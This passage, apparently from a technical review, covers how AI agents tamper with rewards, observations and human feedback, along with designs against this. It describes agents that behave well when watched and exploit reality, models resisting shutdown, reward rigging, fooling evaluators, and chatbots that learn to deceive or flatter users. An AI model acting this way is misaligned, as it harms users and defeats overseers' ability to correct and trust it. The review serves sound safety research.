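| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | reality | exploits | tries to exploit, but must abort | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploits | tries to exploit, but must abort | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | reality | completes the task | exploits | 2.7 |

Under the environment's rules, an honest agent that chose reality and always completed the task would average 1.8. Empirical Sarsa learns to avoid reality because it leads to an abort, but it doesn't learn that behaving well in simulation would prevent the abort. Evolution strategies found the deceptive policy because the algorithm compares whole policies by the reward they earn. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably the best choice here despite their low reward, because they make the flaw in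 the reward function obvious to the supervisor.

Everitt and colleagues suggest that these results carry over to changes in the reward function, so Q-learning may naturally be TI-ignoring and some forms of Sarsa TI-considering. Langlois and Everitt did not test this, since they changed the agents' actions, not their reward functions. Their proofs also apply only to algorithms that store a separate value for each state and action. They also tested REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy directly towards actions that earned more reward. It behaved differently from the other four algorithms, and they left the explanation to future work. This gap is significant because developers often train language models with policy-gradient methods.

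More recent experiments test shutdown in language models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses a test by Schlatter and colleagues in which models worked through a series of questions and learned partway through that requesting the next one would run a shutdown script. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions. The review accepts that some leading models resist shutdown in some situations, but it interprets most of the results for twelve other models as evidence against widespread resistance. *ShutdownMod* (2026) evaluates seven models on coding tasks and real developer logs. The reasons agents gave for not complying include prioritizing the task, which resembles the incentive in the off-switch gridworld.

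Shutdown tests show how a model responds to an interruption, but not whether it would change its own reward function. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024), which treats reward tampering as an advanced form of specification gaming, cites an experiment on that question by Denison and colleagues. They deliberately trained language models in gameable environments and found that sycophancy could generalise to more serious forms of gaming.

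## Learning a goal that the agent cannot influence

A TI-ignoring agent, which plans as if its reward function will never change, accepts corrections but has no reason to seek them. An agent that has to learn its reward function has a reason to seek corrections, because knowing what the user wants helps it choose better actions. But if its actions affect what it learns, it may steer the learning towards a goal that is easy to satisfy.

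In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study agents that learn a reward function and maximise it at the same time. Their main example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. The goal of becoming a banker yields a reward of 10, and the goal of becoming a doctor yields 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", choosing which parent to ask amounts to choosing a goal, so the child asks the mother.

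Now suppose that asking the mother takes 1 point off the child's reward under either goal. The child still asks her, because that yields 9 points and asking the father yields 1. Yet asking the father would have been better under either goal: 10 points instead of 9 for a banker, and 1 instead of 0 for a doctor.

### Riggable and influenceable learning

Armstrong and colleagues describe a learning process $\rho$ by the probability $P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$ that it assigns to each reward function $R$ after a complete history $h_n$ of actions and observations. The average of the reward functions, weighted by these probabilities, is $e_\rho(h_n)$. The agent also has a prior $\xi$ over possible environments $\mu$. In the career example, an environment specifies what each parent would answer.

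A learning process is *unriggable* if the agent can't change its expected result. From any partial history $h_m$, the sum

$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\, e_\rho(h_n)$$

must be the same for every policy $\pi$. Otherwise the process is *riggable*, as it is for the child who knows that the parents disagree.

A process is *uninfluenceable* if learning the reward function amounts to finding out facts about the environment. There must be a fixed rule $\eta$ that gives the probability of each reward function in each environment, such that

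$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi).$$

In the causal graph, the reward function then depends on the environment and not on the agent's history, so no directed path leads from the policy to the reward function. The career example meets this condition if the child knows that the parents favour the same career but not which one. Asking either parent reveals the right goal without affecting it.

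Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can be influenceable. Suppose all four combinations of the parents' answers are equally likely. Each parent is as likely to say "banker" as "doctor", so the child can't shift the expected result by choosing whom to ask. But in the environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child becomes certain that banking is right if it asks the mother, and that medicine is right if it asks the father. No fixed rule can give both goals a probability of 1 in the same environment, so the process is influenceable.

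An influenceable process can go badly wrong even if it is unriggable. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent normally gets a reward if its side wins. Before the flip, it can swap the two reward functions so that it gets the reward if its opponent wins. Each function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent swaps them because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

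Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, then for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward functions, and therefore the same optimal behaviour. The equivalent process may be strange, however. With four equally likely combinations of answers, it can assign the reward function $\tfrac32 R_B - \tfrac12 R_D$ when both parents would say "banker", where $R_B$ and $R_D$ are the banker's and doctor's functions, even though neither parent would have recommended that combination.

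### Direct learning

Everitt and colleagues discuss two ways to make learning uninfluenceable. In *direct learning*, the intended reward function $\Theta_*$ is a hidden variable that determines the rewards, and the user's data $D_t$, such as corrections, demonstrations or spoken instructions, are evidence about it. The diagram has no node for an implemented reward function, so the agent has no such function to tamper with.

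It can still affect the data, for example through the path

$$A_1 \to D_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3.$$

Every directed path from the data to a reward passes through one of the agent's own later actions. Faking a correction would leave $\Theta_*$ unchanged and give the agent worse evidence about it. The agent's only possible incentive to influence the data is therefore to make them more informative about the intended reward function.

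This conclusion needs the same three assumptions as for current-reward-function agents, applied to the user's data instead of the implemented reward function.

A direct learning agent has to include in each simulated future what it would learn along the way, since otherwise it would assign no value to asking the user anything. A programmer could easily accidentally omit this by inferring a best guess of $\Theta_*$ from the data so far and scoring every simulated future with that guess. Everitt and colleagues point out that this produces a TI-ignoring agent instead.

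Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is an instance of direct learning. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the parameter $\theta$ that determines it. This gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn. Under an optimal pair of policies, the robot needs to track only the current state and its belief about $\theta$.

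In one of their examples, a paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.52 and the robot initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Two paperclips are worth slightly more than one item of each kind (1.04 against 1). But a robot that assumes the human is maximising immediate reward would infer from two paperclips that $\theta$ averages 0.75, and make 90 paperclips worth 46.8. If the human makes one of each, the robot infers that $\theta$ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore lowers the value of the human's own items by 0.04 but raises the value of the robot's by 3.2.

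Passive observation can leave the robot uncertain even if the human never makes a mistake. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that if an action is optimal for two possible goals, observing it may leave the robot's belief in the true goal bounded away from 1. For example, filling a kettle may be the best first step for making either tea or coffee, so seeing someone do it doesn't reveal which drink they want.

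### The counterfactual reward function

The second design starts from an ordinary learning process and removes the agent's influence on it. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent told to maximise whatever reward function is written in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write that function itself. If it is instead told to maximise the function that would have been in the envelope if the agent had never been switched on, it gains nothing by writing one.

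Everitt and colleagues replace "switched off" with a fixed policy, $\pi^{\text{safe}}$, that has as little influence as possible on the user's updates. They represent the design with a *twin network*, a diagram with two copies of most variables. One copy contains the actual actions, states and implemented reward functions $\Theta_t$. The other contains the values these variables would have had under $\pi^{\text{safe}}$, including the counterfactual reward functions $\tilde\Theta_t$. The user wants the same thing in both copies, so the actual updates are evidence about the counterfactual ones.

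The agent's reward is $R(S_t; \tilde\Theta_t)$, which scores the *actual* state with the *counterfactual* function. To evaluate a plan, the agent predicts the states and updates that would follow and infers what the user wants. It then works out which updates the user would have made under $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ and scores the predicted states with the resulting functions.

No arrow leads from the agent's actual actions to the counterfactual copy. A path such as $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$ remains, but it again goes through the agent's own later action. Under the three assumptions for current-reward-function agents, the agent can benefit from influencing the actual reward function only if this makes it more informative about the counterfactual one.

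Armstrong and colleagues tested the counterfactual design in a gridworld version of the career example. Money is worth 10 to a banker, a stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and every step costs 0.1. The father is one square away and the mother two. An agent that has asked neither parent averages the two reward functions. The default policy goes straight to the mother, so her answer counts as correct. They trained a standard agent and a counterfactual agent with Q-learning:

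| What the agent knows about the answers | What the standard agent does | Reward by its own measure | Reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
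| The parents agree, on either career | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent asks a question whose answer it can already predict, because it gets the full banker's reward only after hearing the answer. In the second, it avoids a question because the answer would lower its reward. In the third, the process is unriggable, but the agent asks the father because he is closer. The counterfactual agent avoids all three problems.

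However, it does so only relative to the chosen default. If the default policy had gone to the father, his answer would have counted as correct. The design stops the agent from choosing its own goal, but the designer still has to choose a default policy under which the user's updates express what the user wants.

In the rocks-and-diamonds world, a direct learning agent that trusts the user goes to the user as soon as possible, learns that diamonds are the goal and gathers the diamond. A counterfactual agent whose safe policy is to visit the user and stay there also gathers the diamond, because once it has learned how the user makes corrections, it can predict that the user would have chosen diamonds.

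### When the agent misreads the user

Direct learning requires a *likelihood*, the probability of each piece of user data given each possible intended reward function. The agent can't learn this from experience because it never observes the intended function or the rewards that function would give, so the designer has to specify the likelihood.

The effect of a correction depends on how accurate the designer has specified users to be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent is 90% confident that the user wants rocks and 10% that the user wants diamonds, and the user tells it to gather diamonds. If the designer has specified that users state their goal correctly 99% of the time, the agent's belief in diamonds rises to about 92%. At 60%, it rises only to about 14%, and the agent goes on gathering rocks. At 50%, the correction has no effect, however often the user repeats it.

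Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest deriving the likelihood from the assumption that people usually choose actions that serve their goals. But their analysis gives designers reason to expect users to depart from expert behaviour in order to teach. Everitt and colleagues add that data the agent has tampered with need not fit any model of rational behaviour.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error can make a learning agent ignore a shutdown order. One action is worth $2-52\theta$ to the user and another is worth 1, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the agent value the first action at $2+52\theta$. It then prefers that action whatever it believes about $\theta$, so no instruction can change its choice. In 5% of cases the agent has the error and $\theta$ is 1, so the user's reward is −50. These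 cases contribute −2.5 to the expected reward. The other cases can't offset this, because the user's reward is never more than 2.

Adding a shutdown option doesn't help, because the faulty agent ignores the order to shut down. Hard-coding obedience to that order raises the value the user can achieve to 0.9, until the agent finds a way to avoid the place where the order works. The error is in the reward formula, not the likelihood, but Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause the same problem.

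Everitt and colleagues reply that a direct learning agent is right to ignore an update that is wrong or comes from an untrustworthy source. This is reassuring only if the agent can tell good updates from bad ones, which again depends on the likelihood. Milli and colleagues proposed a check in which the agent obeys the human for a trial period, and keeps obeying permanently if its model has failed to predict the human's orders. Carey objects that an agent whose world model treats a good action and a bad one as the same would pass this test and then choose the bad one. He recommends giving the agent a small shutdown module whose code programmers can verify, and ensuring that the agent has no incentive to remove it.

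The counterfactual design avoids specifying the likelihood by hand if the agent can learn how the user's updates arise. This requires the same stable causal mechanisms to operate in the actual world and under $\pi^{\text{safe}}$. Even with a perfect estimate, the agent can ignore a valid correction. For instance, a user might notice a flaw in the reward function only after seeing the agent block a doorway with rocks. If the agent would have stood still under $\pi^{\text{safe}}$, the user would not have made that correction, so the agent disregards it.

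### Deception as a way of asking

An agent with an incentive to gather information may mislead the user as well as question them. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) describes a user choosing between two computers on a cluster. She cares a lot about whether a machine is optimised for graphics or ordinary processors, and only a little about the brand of processor. Both available machines are of the ordinary kind, so if the assistant displayed them accurately, her choice would reveal only her brand preference. The assistant instead makes one look like a graphics machine, learns from her choice which type she prefers, and uses this when it later schedules a job for her.

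This assistant has the same reward function as the user. Emmons and colleagues prove that in some such games, if the user simply picks the option she likes best, every optimal assistant must interfere with what she sees. They also prove that the assistant need not interfere if the two can communicate freely in both directions. Letting the assistant ask questions is therefore the obvious remedy, though they point out that asking before every decision would be cumbersome.

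### Learning compared with ignoring change

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) distinguishes three ways to stop an agent from resisting correction: making it indifferent to the correction, making it act as if the correction will not happen, and making it uncertain about its reward function. TI-ignoring agents use the second method and direct learning agents the third.

A TI-ignoring agent has the stronger guarantee, because learning agents keep an incentive to gain information. But a learning agent can prepare for corrections. If the user stood in a far corner of the rocks-and-diamonds grid, a direct learning agent could work out that it was worth walking there. Everitt and colleagues also expect an agent that considers several possible reward functions to be more careful about side effects. However, learning can take much more computation.

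*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) takes an approach closer to indifference. It gives the agent two versions of every action, one that accepts updates and one that rejects them. It scores both by the value the action would have if the agent rejected updates, and adds a small bonus $\delta$ to the accepting version. If the direct route to a goal is worth 10 and a detour to disable the update button is worth 9, accepting updates on the direct route scores highest, at $10+\delta$. The agent gains nothing from the detour because it can already reject updates without it.

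Everitt and colleagues propose combining learning with the TI-ignoring design. The agent learns its reward function through an uninfluenceable process, but plans as if this learning process will never change. It therefore seeks information about the user's goal without resisting changes to that process. If learning goes wrong, for example because of a bad likelihood, the user can replace the process with one that always returns the current reward function. The agent then becomes an ordinary TI-ignoring agent.

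Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs. The combination also addresses this limitation, because an agent that leaves such modifications out of its plans has no reason to bring them about. It has no reason to prevent them either, so the designers themselves would have to protect the learning process from accidents.

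## Tampering with what the reward function observes

A reward function can be correct and unaltered and still give the wrong reward if the agent feeds it false information. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug lets the car appear to be at its destination without going there, so it stops driving. This is *reward-input tampering*, in which the agent changes the relation between the world and the reward function's input beyond the range the designers intended.

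### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) studies the extreme case of an agent with complete control over its inputs. A *delusion box* sits between the agent and the rest of the world. At each time step the world produces an observation $o^e_t$, the box applies a function $d_t$ to it, and the agent receives $o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$. The agent writes $d_t$ as part of its action.

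A reinforcement learning agent receives its reward, a number between 0 and 1, as part of the observation. It can therefore program the box to report a reward of 1 forever. Let $p$ be the agent's probability that the box exists, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box earns at least $p$ per step on average. Not using it earns at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$, even if the agent would always get the full reward in a world without a box. Using the box is therefore better once

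$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

If $\bar r$ is 0.5, the agent will use the box by the time it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists.

Most agents without a reward signal have the same problem. A goal-seeking agent, which aims to receive certain observations, programs the box to produce them. An agent that aims to predict its inputs correctly programs the box to produce an easily predictable sequence. Ring and Orseau argue, without a full proof, that only a knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box. This agent seeks observations that rule out as many hypotheses about the world as possible, and nothing it programs into the box can give it information about the world outside.

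Scoring the future with the current reward function doesn't help either. Ring and Orseau note that Schmidhuber's self-modifying design, which relies on this method, would not prevent an agent from using the box. If a fake diamond and a real one produce the same input, the current function gives both the same reward.

### Pictures taped to the camera

Everitt and colleagues represent the problem with a partially observed Markov decision process, in which neither the agent nor the reward function sees the state directly. Both receive an observation

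$$O_t = O(S_t;\Theta^O_t),$$

where $\Theta^O_t$ describes how the features that matter for the task appear in the observation. The agent tampers if it pushes $\Theta^O_t$ outside the intended range.

In their partially observed version of the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, the agent sees only four nearby tiles. Its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest observation of the goal area. Each visit to one special tile adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, and each visit to another adds a fake rock. The fakes stay fixed in the agent's view as it moves. Trying to add a fifth fake removes them all. The agent gets the most observed reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

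The diagram contains the path

$$A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2,$$

so it admits a control incentive on the observation function. The intended route, $A_1 \to S_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$, runs through the same observation. A designer who cut the arrow from observation to reward would therefore also remove the incentive to move diamonds.

The model tracks task-relevant features, such as the diamonds, because a camera with a picture taped over it still accurately shows whatever is in front of the lens. The picture changes how the camera's image relates to the diamonds, but not how it relates to the full state of the world. This also makes the current-reward-function remedy hard to apply to observation tampering, because an agent can run a reward program on any input but can't so easily find out what an untampered camera would show in some future state of the world.

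### Shared and separate sensors

If the agent and the reward function use the same observation, tampering that hides information from the reward function also hides it from the agent. This makes it harder for the agent to earn later rewards, because the observation affects them through the agent's next action, along the path $O_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to O_3 \to R_3$.

In an example with invented numbers, a robot has 100 steps left and earns 1 for every step in which its camera shows a diamond in the goal area. Without tampering, it achieves this in half the steps and earns 50. If the robot also steers by this camera and tapes a diamond over it, it earns 1 per step but falls down the stairs after 20 steps. Its total is then 20, so it does better without tampering. But if it steers by a second camera, it can tape the diamond over the first and earn 100.

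Sharing sensors weakens the incentive to tamper with them but does not remove it. A robot that could safely stand still would also earn 100 with its only camera covered, and the car with the faulty GPS receiver no longer needs its location once it has stopped driving.

Like the robot with two cameras, Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learning agent can tamper with its reward and still see the world accurately. It can overwrite only the reward in its observation, whereas the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they see. The difference matters when the environment can alter the agent's code. In a simplified case, Ring and Orseau argue that the optimal reinforcement learning agent acts exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its code. It already has the maximum reward, and it uses its accurate view of the world to keep anything from interrupting it.

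### Rewarding the whole history

A *history-based* reward function takes all the agent's past actions and observations as input, so the reward can depend on whether the agent visited the fake-diamond tile a moment ago, which the latest image alone doesn't show. Everitt and colleagues show that if some deterministic policy reliably does the task, a history-based function exists that avoids the tampering problem. It gives reward only as long as the agent has followed that policy. In the gridworld, this means rewarding the agent only if it takes one step up, walks to the right and then stops.

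The result has little practical use by itself, since anyone who could write such a function could program the policy directly. Designers want a function that detects when the task is done and leaves the agent to find an efficient way to do it. In the gridworld, the function could count visits to the fake-diamond tile and subtract the fakes. That works because the designers know what the tile does, but an agent in a richer world might find a way to fake diamonds that they had not thought of.

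A history-based reward function also can't prevent its replacement, because it no longer determines the reward once another function is in place. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest combining it with one of the designs against tampering with the reward function.

### Rewarding what the agent believes

An agent that tapes a picture of a diamond to its camera has no reason to conclude that it has found a diamond. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance of a diamond in the goal area. If an uncovered camera shows one there, this probability rises to almost 100%. With the picture taped on, the camera would show a diamond whether or not one was there, so the probability stays at 10%. A reward that counts diamonds in the image would then be 1, but a reward equal to the agent's probability would be 0.1.

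Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed computing utility in this way. The agent first infers the most probable model $q_0$ of its environment from its history $h$ of actions and observations. It then averages over the hidden histories $z$ that the model allows:

$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q_0)\,u_{q_0}(h,z).$$

Hibbard's main example is a world of three changing bits, of which the agent sees two. The agent earns a reward of 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third. The bits follow a regular cycle, with a 1% chance of a disturbance at each step. A switch lets the agent set the two bits it sees to any values, but then it has to guess the third from memory. The chance that the cycle has run undisturbed falls to about 90% after 10 steps and 61% after 50. He proves that the agent leaves the switch off, because using it would make the agent's guesses less accurate.

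He shows this only for simple examples, and the argument depends on the world being partly random. In a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model could predict everything without looking, so it would not value further observations.

How the designer turns beliefs into reward also matters. If the reward is proportional to the probability of a diamond, an agent that reasons correctly can't expect to gain by choosing what to look at, because its probability after looking will, on average, equal its probability before. But suppose the reward is 1 whenever the probability is above 50%, and the agent currently believes there is a 60% chance of a diamond. If it looks, there is a 40% chance that it will find no diamond and lose the reward, so it does better by not looking. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) objects more broadly that some utility functions defined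 on the state of the world directly favour self-delusion, so using such a function doesn't guarantee that the agent will avoid it.

Designers must also describe the goal before they know what model the agent will learn. In Hibbard's example, the utility function refers to "the environment variable that is not observed", and the agent has to match this description to part of its model. For a goal such as keeping John Smith healthy, the agent would have to identify both the man and his health. If nothing in the model matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) acknowledges that the utility will also be wrong if the model is wrong.

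### When the predictive model changes

Everitt and colleagues analyse a general version of Hibbard's proposal. An agent that plans with a predictive model usually summarises its history in a *belief state* $B_t$, which might be a list of probabilities or the internal state of a neural network. In their version, the reward function takes this belief state as input instead of the observation.

Two predictive models can represent the same belief differently. One might represent 90% confidence that the diamond is in the goal area as (0.9, 0.1), and the other as (0.1, 0.9). If the reward function uses the first number as the probability that the diamond is in the goal area, replacing the first model with the second would cause the function to reward the agent for keeping diamonds out, even though nothing in the world has changed. Tampering could cause such a change, but so could further training.

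This is the same kind of time-inconsistency that arises when a reward function changes. A TI-considering agent takes it into account and may have an incentive to preserve its predictive model, as the following path shows:

$$A_1 \to \Theta^{PM}_2 \to A_2 \to B_3 \to R_3.$$

Here $\Theta^{PM}_2$ is the predictive model at the second time step, and the agent scores $B_3$ and $R_3$ with its present model. Such an agent might resist training that would improve its predictions, or alter its reward function to match the new model. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its predictive model will stay the same. It has no incentive to influence that model if the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. Everitt and colleagues combine this design with the TI-ignoring design for reward functions. Under their assumptions, the resulting agent has no incentive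 to tamper with its predictive model or its reward function.

The reward function still has to interpret the belief state correctly. If it classifies some unusual belief state as "task complete", the agent can get reward without completing the task by entering that state. A stable predictive model makes correct interpretation possible in principle, because the same beliefs keep the same representation, but someone still has to work out what that representation means.

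The belief state must also contain the relevant information. Training a model to predict observations encourages it to track the real diamonds only if they might affect what the agent sees later. In the gridworld they can, because the agent can clear its camera. If the pictures were permanent and covered the agent's whole view, the real diamonds would make no difference to the model's predictions.

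### Asking the agent what it knows

A designer who can't read an agent's beliefs might try asking the agent about them. In 2021 Christiano, Cotra and Xu coined the term *eliciting latent knowledge* for the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows, including things its developers can't check. Friedl, Ward and colleagues state the problem with causal influence diagrams in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026).

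One example is a system that answers questions about the weather from a report with measurements such as temperature and rainfall. Sunshine affects the measurements but does not appear in the report. The developers see only the report, so their feedback can't depend directly on sunshine, and the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the training reward.

Friedl and colleagues call an answer *truthful* if it is correct, and *honest* if it is the value the agent considers most probable. A football referee who trusts a mistaken linesman gives an honest answer that is not truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, the two properties coincide for an agent that is capable enough and has enough information to identify the right answer. Rewarding correct answers therefore seems a promising way to produce an honest agent.

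The difficulty is that an *evaluation simulator* could earn the same reward. This is an agent that gives whatever answer the evaluator would consider correct. Suppose an evaluator watches the goal area through a camera, and the agent has to say whether a diamond is there:

| Situation | Evaluator's conclusion | Honest agent's answer | Evaluation simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean camera, diamond present | yes | yes | yes |
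| Clean camera, no diamond | no | no | no |
| Picture taped to camera, no diamond | yes | no | yes |

If nobody tampers with the camera during training, the feedback is always correct, but it can't distinguish the two agents, because they give different answers only when somebody has taped a picture to the camera. If the designers then based the reward on the simulator's answers, a taped picture would earn as much reward as a real diamond.

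The impossibility theorem generalises this example. It assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other conditions, and that the training strategy does not distinguish between agents that perform optimally in training. The proof compares two objectives, giving the true answer and matching the evaluator. Both have the same optimal policies in training, so an agent that pursues the second also performs optimally there. The training strategy may therefore produce that agent, which will answer wrongly where the evaluator errs, a case of goal misgeneralisation.

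A companion theorem shows that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the agent can learn to predict them, every optimal agent is an evaluation simulator. This theorem requires that the agent's answer influence nothing else that affects its reward, so it doesn't cover an agent that tapes up the camera itself. The impossibility theorem doesn't need that restriction.

Several of the assumptions make elicitation easier than it would be in practice. The agent and the developers use the same variables, every question refers unambiguously to one of them, and the agent is never mistaken about what it observes. The problem therefore remains even when the meaning of every question is clear.

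The argument depends mainly on the assumption of indifference. Friedl and colleagues use the term to mean that, as far as the developers know, training might produce either agent. The theorem does not give the probability that training will produce the simulator. It also does not rule out strategies that favour honest agents for reasons other than their behaviour in training, such as feedback based on the agent's internal workings, which Friedl and colleagues suggest. An evaluator that never erred under any conditions would also avoid the problem.

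*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a partial answer. The model must state the hidden variables behind its conclusion in ordinary language and give a probability for each, and training penalises probabilities that are inconsistent with one another. A plausible but irrelevant explanation should then incur a penalty. The proposal covers only knowledge that the model can put into words.

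### Detecting tampered measurements

Designers may not need a full account of an agent's beliefs if they can tell when the measurements are false. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced four datasets to test whether a language model's own knowledge could be used to detect false measurements. In one, short Python programs act on a vault that starts with a diamond inside. A "protector" and a "robber" each change the vault, and three measurements then check for an object with a diamond's shine, hardness and printed name.

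In one program, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, and the protector has rewritten the code that reports shine and name. All three measurements indicate a diamond even though it is gone, so this is a *fake positive*. In a *real positive*, all three measurements indicate a diamond and it is still there.

The training data contain 5,000 trusted programs, in which the measurements are always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones. Of the untrusted programs, 40% are real positives and 10% are fake positives, so one in five untrusted programs that pass every measurement has lost its diamond. The detector is trained without labels showing which ones. It starts from a model that can predict the measurements and has to learn to recognise the diamond itself.

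The trusted programs are as ambiguous as the evaluator's feedback in the impossibility theorem, because "the diamond is there" and "all the measurements will show the diamond" fit them equally well. Roger and colleagues therefore score a detector by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake one. A detector that had only learned to predict the measurements would score about 0.5, the same as guessing.

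Another dataset consists of stories in which an AI has to reach a profit target and sometimes deceives the auditor instead, for example with a forged bank website. It has 3,825 training examples, of which 11% are trusted and 13% are fake positives. Across the four datasets, the techniques Roger and colleagues tried beat simple baselines in most cases but fell short of the best possible performance. The researchers wrote or generated the tampering themselves, so the results don't show how well detection would work against a model that had learned to tamper in training.

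Other researchers look for knowledge inside models that give wrong answers. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) describes work by Mallen and colleagues, who trained "quirky" language models to make systematic errors in certain contexts, such as when the name "Bob" appeared. Simple classifiers applied to the models' middle layers could often recover the right answer regardless of what the models said. A belief-based reward function would need this kind of access to an agent's beliefs, but classifiers that are often right provide only a weak guarantee if the agent gains by finding cases where they fail.

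*Mechanistic anomaly detection* flags cases in which a model's internal activity differs substantially from its activity in trusted conditions, without trying to read what the model believes. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested many combinations of internal features and scoring rules. Some detectors separated normal from anomalous cases well on particular tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues think the method may be useful where errors do little harm, but that high-stakes uses will probably need better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

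## Influencing the people who give feedback

When people supply an agent's reward, the reward depends on what they believe, want and feel at the time. The agent may be able to change any of these without altering a reward function or a sensor. A recommender that learns from likes could increase its reward by making its users angry. A chatbot that learns from ratings could do so by convincing a user that it has finished a job when it hasn't.

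### The feedback graph

Three nodes are enough to show the incentive. Let $A$ be the agent's behaviour, $H$ the state of the person who judges it (their preferences, beliefs and mood) and $F$ the feedback, which is the agent's utility. People have to see the behaviour before they can rate it, so it may change them first. The arrows are

$$A \to H, \qquad H \to F, \qquad A \to F.$$

The path $A \to H \to F$ runs from the decision through the person to the utility, so the graph admits a control incentive on the person's state. Ward, Everitt and colleagues point out in a post on causal models of reward hacking that this is true even if the agent acts only once. In the polarising recommender example, a user reads a post before deciding whether to like it, and by then the post may already have made them more emotional. The effect is stronger in longer interactions.

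Designers can't remove the arrow from behaviour to person, because people would then be rating something they hadn't seen. Much of the influence it represents is also welcome. For example, a clear explanation changes what a reader believes, and the reader may rightly rate it highly for that reason.

A modeller can also miss the incentive by drawing the person's preferences as fixed. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks* includes a diagram of reward modelling in which the agent's past behaviour and the human's preferences produce the feedback that trains a reward model. No arrow leads into the preferences, so the diagram shows that the agent could gain by influencing the feedback, but not that it could influence it by changing what the human wants.

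### Chatbots trained on user feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether language models act on this incentive. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model that had already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate the replies. In each round they collected conversations with the current chatbot, then trained it towards the best-rated ones and away from the worst-rated. Conversations lasted only one or two turns. Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds:

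| Setting | What the simulated user rewards | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful desire, such as drug use | To encourage the desire |
| Booking a trip | Hearing no bad news (the user can't see that the booking tool failed) | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky action | Advice that leads to the action, which the user then enjoys | To leave out the risks |
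| Political questions | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

Only the booking and advice settings require the chatbot to change what the user believes or does. In the other two, the chatbot learns to adapt to the user's state by supplying the support or agreement they already want.

In a second experiment, most users in the therapy setting gave good feedback and only 2% rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise this minority from hints about their character, such as gullibility, and behaved appropriately with everyone else. On public tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), it scored about the same as the original model. Paid raters are harder to target because a model usually has no information about the individual who will rate its answer, so it can learn only tactics that work on raters in general.

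The simulated users rewarded harmful replies because the researchers had prompted them to, so these results can't show how many real users would. Williams and colleagues accept that the advice setting is unrealistic, but argue that the problem can arise even if only a small minority of users are vulnerable. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led language models to mislead real raters about factual and coding questions.

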